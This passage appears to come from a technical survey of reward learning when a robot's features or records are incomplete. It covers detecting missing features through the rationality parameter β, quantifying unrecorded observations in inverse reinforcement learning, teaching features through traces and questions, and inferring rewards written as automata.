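| Total distance the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push prevents the robot from learning something false but does not teach it the missing feature. The test was also favourable, because the calibration data included the features that participants corrected, height and cup angle. The study therefore doesn't show how well the robot would recognise a push about something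 entirely new.

Zurek and colleagues used β to divide control of the simulated arm between the person and the robot. They estimate β separately for each known goal. The person's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, capped at 1, so the robot provides three quarters of the movement when β is 4, and the person has full control when β is 1 or below. On the path to the unknown goal, β stayed low enough for the person to keep full control, whereas sharing control according to the posterior would have given it all to the robot. The robot then asks for demonstrations and fits a new cost function to them with a neural network.

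### Missing features that look like noise

The main limitation that Bobu and colleagues describe is that a learner can often explain the behaviour fairly well with the wrong features and then mistake the missing feature for slight noise.

They found an example by having people move the cup from a different starting position while keeping it away from their bodies. Some of the paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop, and the robot explained one of these with a high β and all the weight on avoiding the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies. For one of those paths, the robot correctly inferred a low β. When the robot used all twelve demonstrations, β stayed low, with slightly higher values for the laptop.

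The same thing happens with the rug in room 1. The learner can fit penalties of 1 for a step and 5 for the rug. Scaling these to length 1 gives 0.20 and 0.98, with a β of 5.10. A learner with the laptop on its list instead of the rug gets the same numbers, so β does not reveal when the list has the wrong object.

A few crossings of room 2 may not be enough to reveal the laptop. Suppose the learner sees 95 crossings of room 1 and 5 of room 2, all by the long route, and steps cannot have a negative cost. The best fit then puts all the weight on avoiding the rug, with a β of 1.47. Under this model, the person should avoid the rug 95 percent of the time, which matches the record, so the five crossings of room 2 look like mistakes.

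A richer reward class makes the problem worse. If steps can have a positive reward, then a reward of 1.5 per step, meaning that the person likes walking, fits both rooms as well as the true reward does. Bobu and colleagues allowed only non-negative costs in their experiments with demonstrations, which rules out positive rewards for steps. They point out that an expressive class may always contain a reward that explains a single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations before it can tell that no reward explains them all.

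A threshold for β is hard to set, even in the same example. When the weight on steps has length 1, the person who likes walking has a β of 1.5, hardly more than the 1.47 above, but the model with a β of 1.5 predicts 99.75 percent of choices and the other predicts 95 percent. Their accuracy differs because the two routes differ by 4 steps in total but by only 2 steps on the rug. β depends on such units, and Bobu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

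### How much information is missing from the record

In the cup experiments, the robot is in the same room as the person but lacks a feature. A hospital database poses a different problem, because the doctor may have seen something that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition for which treatment A is best if blood pressure is low and treatment B if it is high. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the database omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

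Benac and colleagues start from the assumption that the doctors are nearly optimal, and ask how much unrecorded information would be needed to make their choices look that way. For each patient n, a list of numbers zₙ stands for everything relevant that is missing from the record. The problem is to choose these numbers and a shared reward so as to

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to (total mismatch between the recorded actions and the optimal policy) ≤ ζ.

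The policy depends on both the recorded observations and zₙ. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and the mismatch ζ cannot fall below some level ζ₀. To reduce it further, zₙ must carry some of the missing information. At the other extreme, zₙ could encode the patient's whole sequence of treatments. The policy could then reproduce every treatment, but we would learn nothing from it.

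The size of zₙ means something only if the reward uses it in a fixed way. Otherwise the learner could divide zₙ by a thousand and multiply its weight by a thousand. Benac and colleagues therefore add it to the reward through a set of bumps with a fixed height:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r₀(x, a) + Σₖ exp(−|x − μₖ|² / 2σ²) · zₙ(k, a).

Here r₀ is a neural network that all patients share, x is the recorded observation, a is the action, and μₖ is the centre of bump k. zₙ(k, a) is a bonus, specific to patient n, for choosing action a when x is near μₖ. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of these bonuses, counted once per patient however many decisions they affect.

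The algorithm has two phases.

1. Set every zₙ to zero. Fit the shared reward r₀, together with a network for Q, the long-run value of each action, so that the recorded actions are probable and Q is roughly consistent with the reward.
2. Freeze r₀. Fit the bonuses, the centres and Q to whatever the first phase left unexplained, with a penalty on the size of the bonuses and another on changes to Q for a patient without any.

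The second phase ensures that the bonuses explain only what the recorded observations could not, but it may not find the smallest bonuses. In the blood pressure example, the first phase gives B an advantage of log 3, or 1.10, so the probability of B is 75 percent when β is 1. Suppose the second phase must raise the probability of every actual choice to 95 percent, which requires an advantage of 2.94. Patients who received B need a bonus of 1.84 and those who received A need 4.04, for an average of 2.40. If the shared reward had given B an advantage of 2.94, only the patients who received A would need a bonus, and the average would be 1.47.

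Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, an agent moves around a square and turns left or right at one or two junctions. A hidden fact determines the correct turn, and the learner sees only the agent's position. The cancer simulator involves 30 monthly decisions on whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The intensive-care data come from 1,684 hospital stays by patients with low blood pressure, to whom clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

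| Data | What the learner sees | Actions matched, ordinary method | Actions matched, with bonuses | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two junctions, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two junctions, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Everything except dormant tumour tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
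| Cancer | Time, dormant tissue, damaged dormant tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages count only actions at the junctions, because the ordinary method matched more than 99 percent of actions elsewhere. The bonuses were mostly near the junctions, and trajectories with different hidden facts had clearly different values of z. In the cancer simulator with time only, the ordinary method failed around months 3, 9 and 22, and the algorithm put large bonuses near those months. So z can indicate where information is missing as well as how much.

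However, the size of z measures how much the reward changes, not how many hidden facts there are. When one hidden fact controls both junctions and the agent turns the same way at each, a single wide bump could account for both turns. If the same fact meant left at the first junction and right at the second, one bump could not account for both.

For intensive care, the comparison between rows is better evidence than the match of about 90 percent. The algorithm fits each patient's bonuses to that patient's own treatments. With 30 bumps and four actions, it fits 120 numbers for each stay, and the average stay contains only about 60 decisions, so a good match is unsurprising even though the penalty keeps most of the bonuses small. Comparing the rows shows that adding weakly predictive variables barely changed the size of z, while adding all the variables more than halved it. The remaining 5.63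 cannot be checked, because nobody knows what the clinicians saw beyond the database. Each experiment also used a single set of demonstrations, without error bars, and Benac and colleagues expect the bumps to be hard to fit when observations have many dimensions.

### Telling the causes apart

A person's behaviour can look wrong to a learner because the learner's reward function lacks a feature, the record lacks something the person saw, or the person made a mistake. The two approaches respond to these causes as follows.

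| Cause | β inferred with the weights | Size of z |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature, and no listed feature can stand in for it | Low under all weights | Small if the recorded observations reveal the feature, otherwise large |
| Missing feature, with a correlated substitute | Can be high | Can be small |
| Unrecorded information | Low where it makes choices look random | Large, especially where choices differ |
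| Plain error | Lower the more errors there are | Can be large, because the method assumes there are few errors |

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a wrong reward class from a wrong behavioural model. β fell after the two careless demonstrations with the laptop, even though the robot knew the right feature. Benac and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that the experts are nearly optimal. A hospital where doctors choose A at random for a quarter of patients can produce the same records as the one where they check blood pressure, and the algorithm would infer missing information in both cases.

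The shared reward r₀ also limits what z can detect. If the recorded observations show which room the person is in, a network can learn a separate reward for each of the two rooms and fit every crossing without any bonuses. The size of z would then be zero even though the learner has no concept of a laptop. The learned reward could then fail in a third room.

The data sometimes contain evidence that neither number reflects. In the two rooms, a β of 0 describes a person who takes each route half the time, but the actual person takes the long route almost every time. Someone choosing at random would be extremely unlikely to take the long route a hundred times in a row, so a learner that checked for this could reject random error as the explanation and suspect a missing feature. Repeated decisions by one patient's doctor could also help, because an unrecorded fact that stays constant should push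 similar decisions in the same direction, while independent mistakes would vary in direction. This check still couldn't distinguish a consistent habit from a preference.

Neither method identifies the missing feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly criticises methods that quantify misspecification for not diagnosing which features are underspecified. Its method, ASQ, detects suboptimality and requests additional demonstrations that target specific features. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when β is below the threshold.

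## Asking people about missing and neglected features, from 2018

A person who takes the long route in room 1 could tell the robot that they are avoiding the laptop. How much this helps depends on the robot's reward class. If the class has no feature for the laptop, telling the robot how much laptops matter can't change the reward until someone teaches it to measure closeness to a laptop. If the class has features for both the rug and the laptop, the robot only needs evidence of how to divide the penalty of 5 between them. It could get some by asking which route the person would take in room 2.

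People therefore need to teach the learner any missing feature and give it more evidence about the weight of any underspecified one. Since 2018, researchers have developed ways of asking people for both.

### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed that when a robot cannot explain a correction, it should ask for data about the missing feature instead of more demonstrations of the task. The journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extends the method, called FERL, to rewards that people teach from scratch.

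The person teaches a feature with feature traces. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they place the robot's hand directly above it and guide the hand away until the distance is comfortable, repeating this in several directions and from several heights. The feature's value should never increase along a trace, so any earlier state has at least as much of the feature as any later state. The person never has to assign the feature a number, which people do unreliably.

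A single trace supplies many comparisons. The traces in the robot experiments averaged 31 states, and 31 states make 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 4,650. A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs. It models the chance that state s has more of the feature than state s′ as

P(s over s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)),

which is the Boltzmann rule applied to feature values instead of rewards. Training minimises

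−Σ log P(s over s′) − λ Σ [log P(s over s′) + log P(s′ over s)].

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs and pushes the feature's value down along each trace. That alone would allow one trace to run from 10 to 8 and another from 3 to 0, so the second sum favours equal values within pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces. λ sets the weight of the second sum. If a trace has to start or end partway through the feature's range, the person can give a percentage.

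When the robot is already at work, the new feature joins the reward as follows.

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β from the push.
2. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks for traces, trains the network and adds the new feature with a weight of zero.
3. The robot returns to the original push and adjusts the new feature's weight according to how much the push changed that feature's total.
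4. It plans a new trajectory with the updated reward.

When the robot starts with no features, the person teaches them one at a time. The robot then uses maximum entropy learning to fit the features' weights to a few demonstrations. These can be enough because a weighted sum of two or three learned features has only two or three weights to fit.

### How well taught features work

The researchers first taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm and compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. Height above the table and closeness to the laptop needed only about four traces each. In one test the laptop was in a different place than during teaching, much as it is in room 2. Most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The least accurate was one that penalised passing over either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between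 them.

Twelve people unfamiliar with the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, with ten traces per feature. Their features had far lower errors than an untrained network, and the errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). Participants found the interface frustrating, and several said they knew which traces they wanted to give.

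To test whether such features lead to better rewards, the researchers compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations. They chose informative demonstrations for the network, which also received more data because a demonstration averaged about twice as many states as a feature trace. The table shows how closely each method's reward matched the true one.

| Features to teach | Teacher | Result |
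|---|---|---|
| One missing from a list of three | Researchers, real arm | FERL closer to the true reward |
| One missing from a list of three | Novices, simulator | FERL closer |
| All of them, one to three | Researchers, real arm | FERL closer overall |
| All of them, one to three | Novices, simulator | No reliable difference |

In both rows with novices, the network still learned from the researchers' demonstrations on the real arm, which favoured the network. FERL kept its advantage when one feature was noisy, but not when every feature in the reward was. When the researchers taught the features, the two methods produced equally good motions for a reward that depended only on height above the table, and FERL produced better motions for rewards that depended on two or three features (p = 0.0097).

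Traces have this advantage partly because they visit places that good demonstrations avoid. Someone who wants the cup kept away from the laptop never demonstrates carrying it over the laptop, so the network has little direct evidence about that region, while every trace for this feature starts there. However, the largest comparison used only 30 demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that the network's shortcomings might disappear with more data.

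FERL also needs the right raw inputs. The researchers assumed that the robot had the objects' positions, and a person cannot teach closeness to a laptop if the robot's inputs don't include the laptop. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned spurious correlations. The researchers therefore gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others, which meant that someone still had to know roughly what kind of feature was missing.

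### Asking which motions look alike

People may find it hard to break what they care about into features they can teach separately. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to learn all the features at once by showing people three trajectories and asking which two are most alike. Two motions that keep the cup low and away from the laptop should seem alike even if one curves left and the other right.

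A network φ converts each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the distance d between two trajectories is the squared distance between their lists. Suppose someone says that A and B are alike and C is the odd one out. Training then reduces

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0),

which reaches zero when C is farther from both A and B than they are from each other, by a margin of at least α. The network can then serve as the base for learning many people's rewards.

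With 1,000 answers from a simulated person, this network led to more accurate rewards than the alternatives in a small grid and on a simulated arm, where each trajectory was described by 2,037 numbers. With 100 answers on the arm, it did no better than chance. An untrained random network was often a better starting point for learning rewards than one trained on people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to spurious features that preference training can introduce.

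Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. A network trained on their pooled answers had about half the error of a random network in predicting the two true features. The rewards fitted to each person's preferences were also significantly more accurate (p = 0.0246), and the features worked about as well for someone whose similarity answers were left out of training. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled to weigh one feature against the other, because two motions can be alike in height but differ in distance from the laptop. The network may have mixed the two features together for the same reason.

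### Asking which feature decided a choice

If the features are already on the list, a question can be much more direct. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people choose between two trajectories and then say which feature was most responsible for their choice. Their model gives feature f a probability proportional to

exp(β × size of f's weight × difference in f between the two trajectories).

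Suppose we ask a person about the two routes in room 1, and β is 1. The routes differ by 4 steps in length, by 2 steps beside the laptop and by 2 steps on the rug. If the laptop has a penalty of 5 and the rug has none, the person names the laptop with a probability of 0.9975. If instead the rug has the penalty and the laptop has none, that probability is 0.00005. A single answer could therefore distinguish these two explanations, even though a million crossings of room 1 could not.

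In a driving simulator with seven features, Basu and colleagues compared these questions with plain comparisons. Ten people answered 20 questions of each type, and the researchers learned a separate reward from each person's answers to each type. On new roads, participants preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions 74 percent of the time. In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently between trajectories when they had to name a feature, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. This may be partly because the algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

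People do not always know which feature decided their choice. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, letting people say they were unsure improved learning. For one true reward, it raised the probability assigned to the correct weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. The probability fell to 0.003 when the algorithm also predicted when people would be unsure, apparently because this more realistic model of the person interfered with the rule for choosing questions.

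### Indifference and neglect

Both kinds of question above presuppose that the person has a stable set of features in mind. But people may neglect something they care about while demonstrating a task. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may let its distance from a laptop vary, just as someone who doesn't care about the laptop may.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* explains why demonstrations cannot distinguish these two people. Its method, ASQ, replaces the single β with a separate βᵢ for each feature, which measures how consistently the person attended to that feature:

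P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ),

where φᵢ is the trajectory's total for feature i and wᵢ is the feature's weight. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probability. A person with a weight of 5 on distance from the laptop and a β of 0 for it cares about the laptop but neglected it. A person with a weight of 0 and a β of 1 is indifferent. Both products are zero, so every possible set of demonstrations is equally probable from either person, and collecting more under the same conditions does not help.

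A question helps because it can change β without changing the weight. If the robot asks for demonstrations that focus on the laptop, the person who cares about the laptop should now keep a consistent distance from it, while the indifferent person has no reason to.

Before it can ask, the robot needs to find the features the person may have neglected. ASQ uses the fact that a feature tends to vary little across demonstrations when people attend to it. Features have different units and natural ranges, so it uses simulations to find out how much variation to expect.

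1. For every subset of the features, simulate a demonstrator who attends to those features and ignores the rest.
2. Draw groups of ten demonstrations from each simulation and record how much each feature varies within a group.
3. Fit two distributions to the variances of each feature, one for when the demonstrator attended to it and one for when they did not.
4. Compare the variances in the real demonstrations with these distributions, and choose the most probable set of neglected features.

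Suppose the observed variation in laptop distance is six times as probable if the person neglected that feature as if they attended to it, and the variation in cup angle is eight times as probable under attention as under neglect. If all sets of neglected features are equally likely beforehand, the set containing only laptop distance gets 76 percent of the probability. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the method needs a short list of features. A language model shortens the list by removing features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

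The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. ASQ fits one set of weights to the old and new demonstrations together but assumes different values of β for each. For the laptop feature, β is low in the old demonstrations and high in the new ones, and the reverse is true for the other features. With a single β, the old demonstrations would count as evidence that the laptop does not matter.

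### Demonstrations about a named feature

The researchers tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The true reward depended on distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the angle of the cup. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then as many as five more on request. With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features did, and came close to a version that was told which feature the demonstrator had neglected. With two, ASQ still had an advantage, but its size depended on which two were neglected.

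Neglecting a feature did not always do much harm. When the demonstrator ignored height above the table, motions that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low, so the learned reward performed well from the start. The simulated demonstrators followed the same choice model that ASQ uses in its calibration simulations. Real people probably neglect features less completely, which could make their neglect harder to detect.

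A study with 12 people and a real Franka arm tested how the robot should ask for demonstrations. It did not test whether the robot could detect neglected features, because whenever the robot named a feature, it was given the correct one. The researchers told participants about all four objectives. Each person then gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three kinds of request. The robot either gave no guidance, first performed the motion it currently rated best, or named the neglected feature. The table shows how the true reward of the robot's chosen motions changed, as a fraction of the range across all test motions.

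| Request | How the robot learned from the demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Same β for all | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its motion | Same β for all | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | Same β for all | −0.017 |
| Robot names the feature | Separate β for old and new | +0.021 |

The request that named the feature did significantly better than the other two only when the robot also used separate values of β. When the researchers used separate values for all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Naming the feature therefore seems to have helped mainly by justifying an assumption about what people were attending to, and the gain was only about 2 percent of the range.

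People given the explanation usually reported emphasising the named feature, and they relaxed their control of the other features. Those who watched the robot's motion often misjudged which feature was the problem. But the request was ambiguous. When the robot mentioned distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. Participants did not find this kind of request significantly less demanding. Five preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's motion and two preferred no guidance.

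### Comparisons aimed at neglected features

Asking for new demonstrations means relying on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. To avoid this, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used the same diagnosis to choose pairs of trajectories for the person to compare instead.

Existing methods can choose the comparisons expected to most reduce uncertainty about the weights. They typically start from the posterior inferred from the demonstrations. If the person neglected the laptop, however, that posterior may assign high confidence to the wrong weight for it, and the first few answers are needed to correct the error. Merker and colleagues therefore approximate the posterior with a Gaussian and edit it before asking any questions.

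| Diagnosis of the feature | Centre of the new prior | Uncertainty in the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated well | Same as in the posterior | Same as in the posterior |
| Neglected | Zero | No preference for any value within the allowed range |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Small, and smaller when a language model is more confident |

Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the most informative questions tend to be about them. If two trajectories differ only in a feature whose weight the robot already knows, the robot can usually predict which one the person will choose, so it learns little from the answer. If they differ in distance from the laptop, different plausible weights imply different choices, so the answer rules out many of those weights.

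The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it. It then sets β to zero for the other features, assuming they had no influence on the answer.

Merker and colleagues tested the new prior in two simulated scenes, trying every combination of one or two neglected features out of four. Averaged over these 20 cases, it achieved 13.0 percent more true reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions. Removing only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations implied about the neglected ones.

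If the robot mistakes a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, performance suffers from the start because the robot resets that feature's weight to zero and has to learn it again. Naming the feature can also become harmful as questions accumulate. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers help determine the neglected feature's weight but don't show how it trades off against the others. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if the laptop's weight grows from 0.3 to 0.9, the maximum length of the remaining weights falls from 0.95 to 0.44.

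Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under each of four conditions (the old or new prior, with or without an explanation). The new prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both), and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The study supplied the correct diagnosis and used simulated demonstrations, so it shows how useful the questions can be when the diagnosis is right. It also scored every reward against the four objectives that the researchers had given participants. Some participants said they would have liked to balance the objectives themselves.

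In a final example, a Franka arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected distance from the cat, the standard method still brought the knife close to the cat after ten questions, while the new prior led to motions that kept clear. For the stove, some of the motions looked more alike than their measured rewards suggested. The feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well. Asking more questions about the feature's weight would not correct this definition.

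### The work left to people

The studies asked participants for quite different kinds and amounts of work.

| Method | What each person did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | Guided a simulated arm along traces | 10 traces per feature |
| Similarity questions | Picked the two most similar of three motions | 100 answers |
| Feature questions | Chose a motion and named the deciding feature | 20 answers |
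| ASQ | Moved a real arm with one feature in mind | 3 demonstrations per feature |
| Targeted comparisons | Chose between two motions | 10 answers per feature |

These amounts do not show which method is most efficient, because the methods start with different knowledge and learn different things. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of their questions with that of the earlier demonstrations on the Franka arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but this difference was not significant with 12 people in each group.

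Some features are difficult to teach with any interface. A person may want a robot's movements to feel comfortable without knowing where a trace for comfort should begin or end. Constraints that switch on suddenly are also hard to trace, because the feature's value does not decline gradually. Similarity questions do not require the person to name the feature, but they give the person no way to say that the robot has learned the wrong criteria for judging two motions alike.

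In all of the user studies, the researchers told participants which feature to teach, which ones to consider or which ones they could name. None of the studies tested whether someone would notice on their own that a robot lacked a feature and then teach it successfully.

ASQ and the targeted comparisons both assume that the candidate list contains everything that matters, whether a person, a learning algorithm or a language model produced it. Suppose a robot with features for steps and rug watches many crossings of room 1. The person takes the long route almost every time, so both features hardly vary. ASQ would most likely infer that the person attended to both and ask no questions, even though the laptop is missing from the list.

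Adding the laptop to the list might not lead the robot to ask a question under ASQ. The number of steps beside the laptop would also hardly vary, so ASQ would probably class all three features as well demonstrated, even though the demonstrations don't show how the penalty is divided between the rug and the laptop. The targeted comparisons are more likely to reveal this ambiguity, because their prior keeps the uncertainty about how a penalty is shared among well-demonstrated features. A question about room 2 would then be informative, if the robot's possible questions include a room where the laptop is not beside the rug.

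## Rewards written as automata and program code, from 2018

The rewards described so far score each step separately and add up the scores. Some tasks also depend on the order of events. For example, a robot may have to fetch a key before it can open a door. Since 2018, researchers have inferred rewards that can depend on earlier events, first as logical formulas and automata and later as computer programs.

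### Why order needs memory

Picture a corridor of three cells, with a key on the left, the start in the middle and a locked door on the right. The state is the robot's position. Compare two walks:

- start, key, start, door
- start, door, start, key

Only one of the two walks completes the task, the one that reaches the key before the door. But both walks include two steps at the starting position, one at the key and one at the door, so any reward that depends only on position gives them the same total if there is no discounting.

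Discounting makes the totals differ but does not solve the problem. If K, S and D are the rewards for the key, start and door cells, the correct walk scores higher by (γ − γ³)(K − D), which is positive only if K is greater than D. In that case, a robot that can stand still does better by never going to the door. It can wait at the key if K is at least S, and at the start otherwise.

A person could fix this by adding a feature for whether the robot has the key, but they would have to know beforehand which past event matters. Recording the whole history avoids that choice, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the task. A finite automaton keeps only the part of the history that matters. It has a fixed set of nodes and moves between them as events occur.

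| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Robot reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Robot reaches the door | Finished | 1 |
| Any | Anything else | Same node | 0 |

An automaton that gives rewards in this way is called a reward machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines it as a set of nodes, a starting node, a set of labels, a rule that gives the next node for each node and label, and another that gives the reward. A separate labelling function assigns a label to every state, such as "key" to the left-hand cell.

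The agent then plans over pairs of state and node. The corridor has three cells and the machine has three nodes, so there are nine pairs. The reward depends only on the current pair and the next state, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again. A machine with two nodes can also express the one-time penalty of 10 for passing a laptop, which was an earlier example of a wrong form. It subtracts 10 on the first step beside the laptop, then moves to its other node and subtracts nothing for later steps beside the laptop.

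### Choosing among 930 rules

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues inferred rules called task specifications in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). A trajectory gets a reward of 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it breaks it. In their test grid, a robot must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges.

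They showed that an ordinary reward can fail on the lava rule alone. They left out the water, fitted a reward by maximum entropy learning, and got an agent that avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile, the same reward led the agent through the lava. The lava penalty is finite, and with their γ of 0.69 a recharge five steps later is worth only 16 percent as much as an immediate one, so the benefit of recharging sooner can outweigh the penalty. A specification prevents this because a trajectory that touches lava gets 0 whatever else it achieves.

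The robot already knew the rule about lava and recharging, and had to infer the rule about water from five demonstrations. The candidates were 930 formulas that combine the four tile colours with "not", "and", "if", "always so far", "at some time" and "since". For each formula, let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it and q the probability that random actions would. Its score is

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

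and the method rules out any formula with p below q. The probability of a formula grows exponentially with its score times the number of demonstrations.

Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy two formulas, and random actions satisfy the first 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. The second formula, which is harder to satisfy by chance, is then 9⁵, or 59,049, times as probable as the first. A formula can also get the higher score when one of the demonstrations breaks it. If four of the five demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy 1 percent of the time, it scores 3.19. A formula that all five satisfy, and that random actions satisfy 10 percent of the time, scores 2.30.

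The narrowest of several nested rules always scores highest if the demonstrations satisfy them all. A rule that accepted only the five demonstrated trajectories would outscore nearly every other rule, and the search avoids it only because it is not among the 930 formulas. Preventing overfitting therefore depends heavily on the choice of grammar.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best-scoring formula without computing q for every candidate, by using the fact that some formulas imply others. The method assumes known dynamics, a finite number of states, trajectories of fixed length, and enough representative demonstrations for p to be accurate. The proof does not show that the best-scoring formula is the true one. The algorithm did find the true rule in the experiment, after 95 seconds and 172 calculations of q, but this is one success on one small grid,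 with the true rule among the candidates. The rule was that a robot that has been in water must dry off before it recharges.

The score cannot distinguish the rug rule from the laptop rule either. In room 1, exactly the same trajectories satisfy "never step on the rug" and "never pass the laptop", so p and q are equal for both rules.

### Searching without a fixed list of rules

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, adapted a form of maximum entropy learning that handles chance outcomes, and reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length.

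The search space then grew from a list of formulas to all finite automata over a set of colours, which is infinite. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, looked for the automaton that minimises

size of the automaton + θ × surprise of the demonstrations.

Size is the number of bits needed to write the automaton. Surprise is the negative log-probability that a noisy planner pursuing the task would produce the demonstrations. The size term penalises an automaton that memorises the demonstrations. The search, called DISS, repeats four steps.

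1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with all the trajectories labelled so far as successes or failures. At the start there are none.
2. Find a point where the demonstrator's choice is surprising under that automaton.
3. Take a trajectory that the planner would be likely to follow from that point instead, and reverse its label.
4. Add it to the labelled trajectories, and from time to time go back to one of the best automata found earlier.

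In one demonstration, the robot slips into the water and visits a drying tile on its way to recharge. This detour would be surprising if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, so DISS labels the direct route a failure. A small automaton consistent with that label includes the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging.

The experiments used the same kind of grid with θ set to 1. Given one unfinished demonstration and the rule about lava and recharging, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Given two complete demonstrations and no rule, it recovered the drying rule and also learned that touching lava ends any chance of success. DISS did much better than trying automata in order of size, but it is not guaranteed to find the best automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also made the task easier by ignoring blank tiles and repeated colours.

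Some transitions in the learned automata were wrong, largely because they made no difference within the planner's 15 steps. The paper presents this as a fundamental limit of demonstrations, since nobody can learn by watching that a task requires avoiding lava if the environment contains none.

### Inferring the labels as well

The methods above receive tile colours as labels, so a person still supplies the atomic features. Shehab and colleagues infer the labels too. Their method's input shows which cells the agent visits and how it acts, but not the rewards, labels or nodes. The method searches every combination of a machine with up to a chosen number of nodes and an assignment of labels to cells.

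An agent with a reward machine chooses its action from its current cell and node. If it acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the corridor, the robot first goes left from the start, but goes right from there once it has been to the key, so these two histories need different nodes. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, finds the machines and labels that send every such pair of histories to different nodes. A machine with a node for every history would always do this, so the learner needs the limit on nodes. Shehab and colleagues aim for a machine with as few nodes as possible. An earlier method then fits the rewards.

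Their main theorem shows that with n cells and machines of at most u nodes, histories of up to n × u² steps are enough, because longer ones rule out no more candidates. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most n × u × u combinations of the agent's cell and the two machines' nodes. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves both machines in the same nodes at the end. Any contradiction between two long histories therefore also appears between two shorter ones.

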